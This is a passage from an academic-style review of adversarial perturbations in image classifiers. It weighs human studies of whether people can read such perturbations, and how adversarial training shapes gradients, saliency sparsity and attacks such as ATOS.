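The researchers made these perturbations by attacking six networks together. Because participants would be using different screens, each perturbation also had to keep working when the picture was randomly rotated, shrunk or shifted. As with averaged and universal perturbations, these requirements favour patterns that many networks share, so an ordinary perturbation, computed for one network and one photograph, may influence people less. The retinal layer seems to matter less than Elsayed and colleagues suspected, because Veerabadran and colleagues couldn't detect a reliably strong increase in bias from adding it.

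### Guessing what a machine answered

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to "think like a machine" and guess its answer. The participants worked online, and each picture stayed on the screen until they responded. The pictures came from earlier attacks, none of which took human vision into account.

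Many of these pictures were fooling images, which begin as meaningless patterns instead of photographs. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changes the pattern and keeps the versions that a network labels most confidently. Some results consist of regular shapes, such as a golden blob that the network AlexNet labelled "bagel", and others look like television static. The remaining experiments used perturbed digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

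Zhou and Firestone reported mainly how many participants beat chance, which was between 81% and 98% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network:

| Pictures | Options | Participants | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
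| 48 fooling images with regular shapes | Network's label or a random one | 185 | 74.2% | 50% |
| The same | Network's first or second choice | 181 | 61.6% | 50% |
| The same | All 48 labels | 161 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 174 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 fooling images like static | Which of the 8 fits a given label | 167 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| 100 perturbed digits | The nine wrong digits | 164 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
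| 22 photographs with a corner patch | Network's label or a random one | 195 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 objects with an altered texture | Network's label or a random one | 368 | 59.6% | 50% |

The fooling images are the least informative about perturbation heatmaps because they have no original photograph, so we can't check whether an attack changed part of an object, such as a minivan's wheel. They do show that a network's strange answer can make some sense to people.

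The digit results are more relevant to the question. The images were made with Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack, which changed up to 14% of the pixels. Participants knew to pick a digit other than the obvious one. They matched the network's answer about one time in six, compared with one in nine by guessing. Although 89% of them beat chance, the average participant could read very little from the perturbation.

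People did much better with the corner patches, which came from LaVAN, an attack that can make a classifier label a daisy a "jaguar" by changing only the edge of the picture. The LaVAN paper had noted that the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the target. Each option came with five photographs of its class, and participants may well have compared the patch with those. This is content alignment of a sort, but without location alignment, since the patch lay away from the object, in a corner that people don't need to see to recognise a daisy.

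Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the images, in the sense of seeing at once what they showed. They compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog but that nobody mistakes for one. They also doubt that people could find the gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network mistook for a gibbon after a tiny change to every pixel. That kind of change is more typical of adversarial perturbations than a visible patch is.

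### How far the agreement goes

The dispute over these results begins with how participants were scored. With 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network on one image in 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted every participant with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, and half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this measure. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the images. The original measure is a reasonable way to establish that people do better than chance, but it gives almost no information about how much better.

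A few images also account for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence. When people could choose from all the labels, their agreement with the network was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone stress that the network's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. Many images give people a hint of the right kind of object, but usually not enough to single out the network's label.

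Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the options. They showed 100 people ten of the fooling images, each with four labels that all suited the picture in some visible way. For a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano", the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". On average, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people saw the same images with random alternatives and chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. People had apparently been ruling out labels that didn't fit the colour or shape at all.

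The researchers picked alternatives that they thought would tempt people, which partly explains the low agreement. But the same alternatives were among the network's 1,000 classes, and it still chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make the choice harder by offering people the network's second-ranked label, and agreement was still 61.6%. Dujmović and colleagues point out that when a network gives one label nearly all its confidence, its second-ranked label won't necessarily tempt people.

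The choice of image mattered as much as the choice of labels. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five images for each class, and a separate group of 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. With random alternatives, people's agreement with the network was well above chance for the best images and well below it for the worst, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement among networks did not ensure that people would agree with them either. In a further test, with 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, people did better than chance when the alternatives were random and slightly worse when they were tempting.

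The two teams' results for static look contradictory. Zhou and Firestone found above-chance agreement on all eight of their images. Dujmović and colleagues asked 200 people which of three images of static fitted a label. Agreement was at chance for both networks they used, and no individual image scored above chance. The difference may lie in how the images were made. Zhou and Firestone noticed that, on close inspection, the evolved static often has a small object near the middle. Dujmović and colleagues started from random pixels and followed the network's gradient, as most adversarial attacks do. Their result is more relevant to ordinary perturbations, and it suggests that people can't read such a pattern by itself. But their test left out the photograph that a real perturbation would alter.

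Zhou and Firestone argue in advance that where people fail, their eyesight may simply be too weak to pick up a tiny perturbation, which would tell us little about how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same algorithm produced both readable and unreadable images, and that networks also fail on changes of colour or pose that anyone can see. This reply is convincing for fooling images, where the pattern is easy to see. For small perturbations, the limits of eyesight must matter to some extent, but the later finding of a bias at 2 levels means that they can't block everything.

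### Accepting the wrong label

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) used an ordinary untargeted attack on one network, a ResNet-101. They altered ImageNet photographs from 20 classes in at most ten small steps, which lowered the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. Five online workers then saw each adversarial image with the network's new label and answered yes or no to whether the label was relevant. At least four of the five said yes for 22.01% of the labels.

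People could have accepted more than a fifth of the labels without being fooled by the attack, because many ImageNet photographs contain several things and only one of them is the official label. "Wing", for example, is a fair label for a picture of an airliner. When Stock and Cisse asked the same question about the network's mistakes on unaltered photographs, people accepted more than half of them. An untargeted attack tends to push the network towards another label it already scored fairly high, and that object is often really there. To measure influence, the researchers would have had to show other people the same labels with the unperturbed photographs, and they report no such control. The yes-or-no question also has no fixed chance level, since five people tossing coins would accept 19% of the labels and five strict judges would accept none that were wrong.

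In the second part of the experiment, workers saw only the eight regions of the picture that counted most towards the network's prediction. LIME, a method for explaining predictions, found these by dividing the picture into small regions, hiding random combinations of them, and fitting a simple linear model to the changes in the network's output. Acceptance rose to 30.80% when workers saw this explanation instead of the whole picture.

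Some explanations pointed to something real in the picture. After the attack, the network called a jeep an "ambulance", and the explanation highlighted a red cross on the vehicle, which helps a viewer understand the mistake. For other pictures, such as one labelled "honeycomb", Stock and Cisse found that hiding the surroundings made the remaining regions ambiguous, so a wrong label became plausible. Workers agreed with the network on these pictures because they could see less of the image.

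Stock and Cisse conclude that explanations reduce the impact of adversarial mistakes on users. Acceptance is a poor measure of that, because a user who has to catch errors is worse off if an explanation makes "honeycomb" seem reasonable. The experiment also doesn't measure understanding, since nobody had to say why the network had erred or predict its next answer. Covering the red cross and asking people whether the network would still answer "ambulance" would have come much closer to measuring it.

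### Influence and the bright region

None of these participants saw a perturbation heatmap, and most of the perturbations that influenced people would make a poor one. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues both used the iterated fast gradient method, which tends to change the whole picture, so a heatmap would have no small bright patches to compare with object parts such as a wheel or a wing.

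The same perturbation had less effect on people when it was upside down, and they preferred the original to its mirror image. So the pattern has to line up with the photograph in some way, but not necessarily at the parts people rely on. It might work by strengthening or breaking outlines anywhere in the scene. To find out, researchers could confine the perturbation to the regions that ClickMe players painted, confine one of equal strength to an equally large area elsewhere, and compare how far each shifts people's choices.

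Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, compared with results from *Adversarial Alignment*, gives some reason to expect that the perturbations that influence people more can differ from those that better match where people say they look. Veerabadran and colleagues perturbed the same photographs using convolutional networks and vision transformers, then asked 396 people which version looked more like the target. People clearly preferred the transformers' version (d = 0.91). Its perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength. In *Adversarial Alignment*, however, perturbations of convolutional networks matched the ClickMe maps much better, on average, than those of transformers. The two studies used different attacks and mostly different networks, so the comparison is rough.

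## Whether the answer depends on how the model was trained

Some of the disagreement about perturbations may arise because researchers attack different kinds of network. On this view, the perturbations of a standard model need not look like anything to people, whereas those of an adversarially trained model often do. Heshmati and colleagues' explanation is that standard networks tend to rely on non-robust features, so attacks on them can go unnoticed. Robust networks, which withstand small perturbations, rely less on these features, so most attacks on them either fail or make a change that people can see and understand.

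Most of the evidence for this view concerns the pattern of the perturbation or of the input gradient that the attack follows. There is much less evidence on whether robust training moves perturbations to the parts of an object that people rely on to recognize it.

### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training photographs. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause. With θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, the problem is:

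minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes adversarial training as alternating between two steps. The computer first attacks the current network, usually with PGD, to find perturbations that raise the loss as much as possible within a size limit. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed photographs. Training is slow because the old perturbations may not work on the adjusted network, so the computer has to attack again before the next adjustment.

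Tsipras and colleagues use a toy dataset to show how adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and many features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the others is nearly pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean with the same sign as the label, say +0.04 or −0.04. With 10,000 of these weak features, their average almost always has the right sign, so a standard classifier will use it. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.08 can give their average the wrong sign, and the classifier will then be wrong almost every time. Adversarial training leads to a classifier that uses only the first feature, which is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.08 can't turn 1 into −1.

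On this dataset, a robust classifier must give up some ordinary accuracy, because any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The two classifiers would also produce different perturbation heatmaps. The averaging classifier has the same small slope for all 10,000 weak features, so its heatmap would be faint and even, while the other's would have a single bright spot. Training can therefore determine where a heatmap is bright. But the other classifier keeps the first feature because it is strong, and something that isn't part of the object, such as a dealer's watermark in the corner of a minivan photograph, could be just as strong.

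Tsipras and colleagues argue that people ignore small perturbations, so a network trained to ignore them will be closer to human vision. Their argument explains why such a network would stop using faint patterns that people can't see, but not why it would stop using conspicuous ones that people consider irrelevant.

The toy result also depends on the norm. Against an attacker with an l2 limit, the averaging classifier is the safer of the two, because reversing the average typically takes a change with an l2 norm of about 4, while reversing the first feature takes a little more than 1.

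### Gradients that people can recognise

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the input gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, even though the researchers had only rescaled the gradients and clipped extreme values. They describe these experiments as exploratory.

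They also attacked the networks with much larger perturbations than they had used in training. These were the l2 limits, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Images | Limit in training | Limit for the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 40 |

The altered pictures from the adversarially trained networks took on typical features of another class and could often pass for members of it, while those from the standard networks looked like noisy copies of the original. The limit on the size of the change was the same for both kinds of network, so size can't explain the difference. This strongly supports the view that training affects how the pattern looks.

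However, these perturbations are larger than the ones most heatmaps show. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 norm of 40 spread evenly would change every pixel value by about 26 levels out of 255. The training limit of 1 would change each value by less than one level.

Researchers call a network's gradients perceptually aligned if following them towards a class gives the picture visible features of that class. Adversarial training can produce such gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found them under randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, they suggest that such gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers.

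A network can have perceptually aligned gradients without being highly robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports such gradients in networks trained against only very small perturbations. These networks were about as accurate on ordinary photographs as standard ones. Aligned gradients also seem to contribute to robustness, because *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) finds that training a network directly for them makes it more robust.

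*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) explains perceptually aligned gradients by off-manifold robustness, which is resistance to changes that make a picture unrealistic. Suppose one change widens the stripe on a badger's face, which leaves a realistic badger, and another adds static. If the network's slope is 3 for the stripe and 4 for the static, its gradient will look mostly like static. If training reduces the slope for static to 0.5 and leaves the slope for the stripe at 3, the gradient will look mostly like a stripe. A gradient can therefore become readable even if the network has learned nothing new about badgers.

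*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, points out that claims about the human alignment of robust vision models rest mainly on visualisations. The term "perceptually aligned" therefore does not necessarily mean that alignment was tested with people.

### Alignment with the photograph

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify how closely the gradient resembles the photograph instead of judging it by eye.

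For a linear classifier with two classes, this number is exactly the classifier's robustness. With x for the picture and z for the weights, the classifier returns the sign of ⟨x, z⟩. To flip the sign, a change e has to contribute more than |⟨x, z⟩| in the opposite direction. A change of a given length contributes most when it points straight along z or straight against it, and it then contributes ‖e‖ · ‖z‖. The smallest change that reaches the boundary between the classes therefore has this length:

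ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(angle between x and z)|

The gradient of this classifier is z, and Etmann and colleagues define alignment as |⟨x, gradient⟩| / ‖gradient‖. Robustness and alignment are therefore the same number. For a picture of two pixels, x = (3, 4), three sets of weights give:

| Weights z | Robustness and alignment | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (−3, −4) |
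| (1, 0) | 3 | (−3, 0) |
| (4, −2) | 0.89 | (−0.8, 0.4) |

In the first row, the smallest perturbation is an exact negative of the photograph, which anyone would recognise. But its heatmap would be bright wherever the photograph is bright, including the sky above the minivan. Perfect alignment in this sense means matching the photograph, and the photograph doesn't show which parts matter for recognition.

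If a constant b is added to the score, robustness and alignment are no longer always equal. Robustness becomes |⟨x, z⟩ + b| / ‖z‖, which can exceed the alignment by up to |b| / ‖z‖. With z = (4, −3) and b = 10, the picture above has a robustness of 2 and an alignment of 0. Etmann and colleagues derive a similar bound for neural networks, using an estimate of robustness that treats the network as linear around the photograph. Some of a network's robustness can therefore come from its constant terms rather than from alignment.

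The link between robustness and alignment was tested on 16 networks trained on MNIST and seven versions of ResNet50 fine-tuned on ImageNet. Penalising large loss gradients made these networks robust without adversarial training. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness, while on MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off.

For individual ImageNet photographs, however, robustness and alignment showed no correlation. Without absolute values, the median match between photograph and gradient was about zero, so the gradient resembled a negative of the photograph about as often as the photograph itself. The median alignment, which uses absolute values, rose because the signed values became more spread out. We therefore can't use the link between robustness and alignment across networks to predict whether the gradient for a particular photograph will resemble it.

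Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability, partly because alignment depends on how the picture encodes colour. Suppose a picture has one white pixel of sky, with the value 1, and one black pixel of tyre, with the value 0. A network sensitive only to the sky pixel has an alignment of 1, and one sensitive only to the tyre pixel has an alignment of 0. If the values run from −0.5 to 0.5 instead, both networks have an alignment of 0.5.

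### Why the maps become sparse

Most values in these gradients are also close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the l-infinity limit that adversarial training usually places on perturbations.

The simplest example is a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, that should be positive. To reduce the score as much as possible, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to e lowers every pixel with a positive weight by e and raises every pixel with a negative weight by e. The score then falls by e(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is e times the l1 norm of the weights. Training against this attacker therefore acts as a penalty on the l1 norm, and such a penalty tends to concentrate the weight on a few pixels.

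Suppose pictures of the positive class have the values (2, 1), so the first pixel is the stronger clue. Two sets of weights give the same score of 2 before an attack:

| Weights | Score after the worst l-infinity change of 0.5 | Score after the worst l2 change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.40 | 1.55 |

Against the l-infinity attacker, it is better to ignore the weaker pixel, but against the l2 attacker it is better to use both.

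Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They study a variant of adversarial training that penalises how far an attacker could push the network's output towards the wrong class. As the amount of data and the number of neurons grow, and the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the best achievable accuracy. When several classifiers reach that accuracy, the training favours one with low complexity and a small average l1 norm of the gradient. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or the original form of adversarial training.

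In their experiments, they measured sparsity in ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. One of their measures is the Hoyer sparsity of the gradient g, which has d entries:

(√d − ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Hoyer sparsity is 0 if all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 if only one entry differs from zero. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't affect it, so a network can't score higher just by having smaller gradients. Training against larger l-infinity perturbations gave sparser gradients on both datasets, while training against l2 perturbations somewhat reduced sparsity on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that the l-infinity limit produces the sparsity, since the l2 networks also had adversarial training.

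In small networks that distinguished frogs from ships, the gradients had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 with standard training, 0.20 with ordinary adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant from the proof. Even the sparser gradients were far from being concentrated in a few pixels. In the ImageNet networks, most gradient values were tiny, but very few were exactly zero.

A perturbation heatmap from an l2 attack would show this concentration fairly well, but one from the fast gradient method can remain almost uniformly bright.

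None of these measurements involve people. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the sizes of the gradient values, so if the large values moved from a minivan's wheel to the road, the score would stay the same. The gradients also became sparser and more structured when Lunk and colleagues computed them for the wrong class, using "goldfish" and "tennis ball" for a photograph of a hummingbird. A sparse, structured map therefore doesn't necessarily show the evidence for the correct class.

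### Grouped maps and human maps

The l1 argument works for other norms too. When perturbations are small, each way of limiting them amounts to a particular penalty on the gradient. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* uses this to choose the structure of the gradient before training begins.

Suppose the values in the 4 by 4 grid from the first heatmap example are slopes instead of changes. The four patches have l2 norms of 5, 1, 0 and 2. An attacker who can change every pixel by e can raise the loss by 12e, because the absolute slopes add up to 12. If the attacker can change each patch by an l2 norm of e, the loss rises by (5 + 1 + 0 + 2)e, or 8e. Training against the second attacker penalises the sum of the gradient's patch norms, as StrAttack does for a perturbation. This kind of penalty favours gradients concentrated in a few patches.

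The researchers trained EfficientNet classifiers on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They measured sparsity with the Gini index and also calculated DiffROAR, which tests whether the pixels a map ranks highest are more useful for predicting the class than those it ranks lowest. Higher is better:

| Penalty on the gradient | Gini index | DiffROAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
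| l1, weak | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| l1, strong | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Patch norms, weak | 50.1% | 2.57% | 86.8% |
| Patch norms, strong | 52.7% | 0.40% | 83.8% |
| l1 plus squared l2 | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

A moderate penalty improved DiffROAR, but the sparsest maps scored little better than those from standard training. The strong patch penalty produced maps that were sparser than the standard ones but much worse at ranking useful pixels. So a sparse map doesn't necessarily show what is useful for the task, let alone what people use.

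The researchers also used an artificial dataset in which they knew which pixels distinguished the classes. The standard network's map was stronger at pixels that only showed where the object was. With the l1 penalty, the share of highlighted pixels that were distinguishing rose from 16% to 31%, and the share of distinguishing pixels that were highlighted rose from 44% to 65%. This gain in accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the maps. But the dataset's design determined which pixels counted as distinguishing, whereas people looking at a photograph may rely on only some of the features that separate its class from others.

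The researchers had to supply information about where people look to bring the maps closer to human gaze. In their experiment with bird experts' gaze, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency and gaze maps rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

*Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) describes a kind of robustness in which an attacker could change the network's answer only by changing the object's own pixels, which would by definition bring perturbations closer to the object. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't require this, because it limits the size of a change but not its location. In the ClickMe comparison, attacks on adversarially trained networks still affected the surroundings at least as much as the object.

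### The same attack on standard and robust networks

Heshmati and colleagues tried their group-sparse attack, ATOS, on both kinds of network. ATOS slides a square window over the picture in small steps, so the windows overlap. With δ_b for the part of the perturbation inside window b, the penalty is the sum over all windows of:

1 − exp(−‖δ_b‖₂² / 2σ²)

An unchanged window adds 0 to the penalty, and a window whose change is much larger than σ adds almost 1. The attack reduces σ in stages, so by the end the penalty roughly counts the windows that contain any change.

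The overlap encourages changes to cluster without fixing the clusters to a grid. For example, if windows four pixels wide move along a row one pixel at a time, one changed pixel touches four windows. Two neighbouring changed pixels touch five between them, and two distant ones touch eight. For ImageNet, the windows were 16 pixels wide and moved two pixels at a time.

ATOS fooled two standard networks, ResNet152 and a vision transformer, on every photograph. In an untargeted attack on ResNet152, the version that also limits the strength of the change altered 1,342 pixels on average, compared with 9,324 for StrAttack. ATOS also had the best interpretability scores among the attacks in that comparison, but those scores are computed from the network's own gradients, not from human judgments. When the attack made the transformer label a chickadee "vacuum", the perturbation lay only partly on the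 bird. It also followed the square patches into which the transformer divides its input, a pattern that depends on the network's design rather than on the bird.

Heshmati and colleagues then attacked two robust networks that rank among the best on a public list. These correctly classified 58% and 60% of test pictures under AutoAttack. ATOS still succeeded every time, but the changes were now plainly visible, and the researchers judged that they resembled the new class. When the attack had no fixed target, the new label tended to be closely related to the original. In one case, both networks were led to answer "snail", but the changes that caused this looked different for each network.

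This contrast fits the view that the answer depends on training, but the evidence is thin. The paper shows results for only two photographs, and the researchers themselves judged what looked meaningful. The robust networks also have different designs from the standard ones, and the researchers relaxed the limits on the size of the change to make the attacks work. Tsipras and colleagues used the same limit for both kinds of network, so their comparison is better evidence that training makes the difference.

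Robust training also doesn't guarantee a readable perturbation, because what people see depends on the attack as well as the network. On the same robust networks and photographs, FWnucl's perturbations looked like noise. StrAttack's were not always meaningful, and its result for a slug was a clear failure. GSE's made more sense than StrAttack's, but GSE sometimes failed to change the label.

### When the change creates another object

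Heshmati and colleagues call the pictures from the robust networks counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual image is a meaningful picture, close to the original, that the network assigns to a different class. It can show what the network would classify as an example of that class, which is different from what a perturbation that people can't see shows.

Suppose an attack turns a slug into a snail by drawing a shell on its back. If the shell is convincing, a person would also call the animal a snail, so the label is no longer wrong. The heatmap would be bright where the shell was added, but people may look elsewhere to recognise the slug. The pattern would therefore have excellent content alignment, while the heatmap might have poor location alignment with the original animal. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that changes as large as those in their pictures could change an image's true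 class.

Researchers need to test people to find out whether a perturbation is hidden or creates another object. They could increase the perturbation gradually and record when the network changes its answer and when people do. If the network switches to "snail" at an l2 norm of 5 and most people switch at 30, the perturbations in between change the network's answer but not most people's. If both switch at about 30, the attack has produced an image that most people also see as a snail.

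In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether small perturbations change which object people report seeing. Perturbations computed from standard networks hardly affected people's answers, but perturbations of the same size from adversarially trained networks often changed them and could steer them towards a chosen class. These results are more direct evidence that the answer depends on training than researchers' judgments of their own pictures. They also mean that some perturbations change what people see despite being small enough that researchers would expect no effect.
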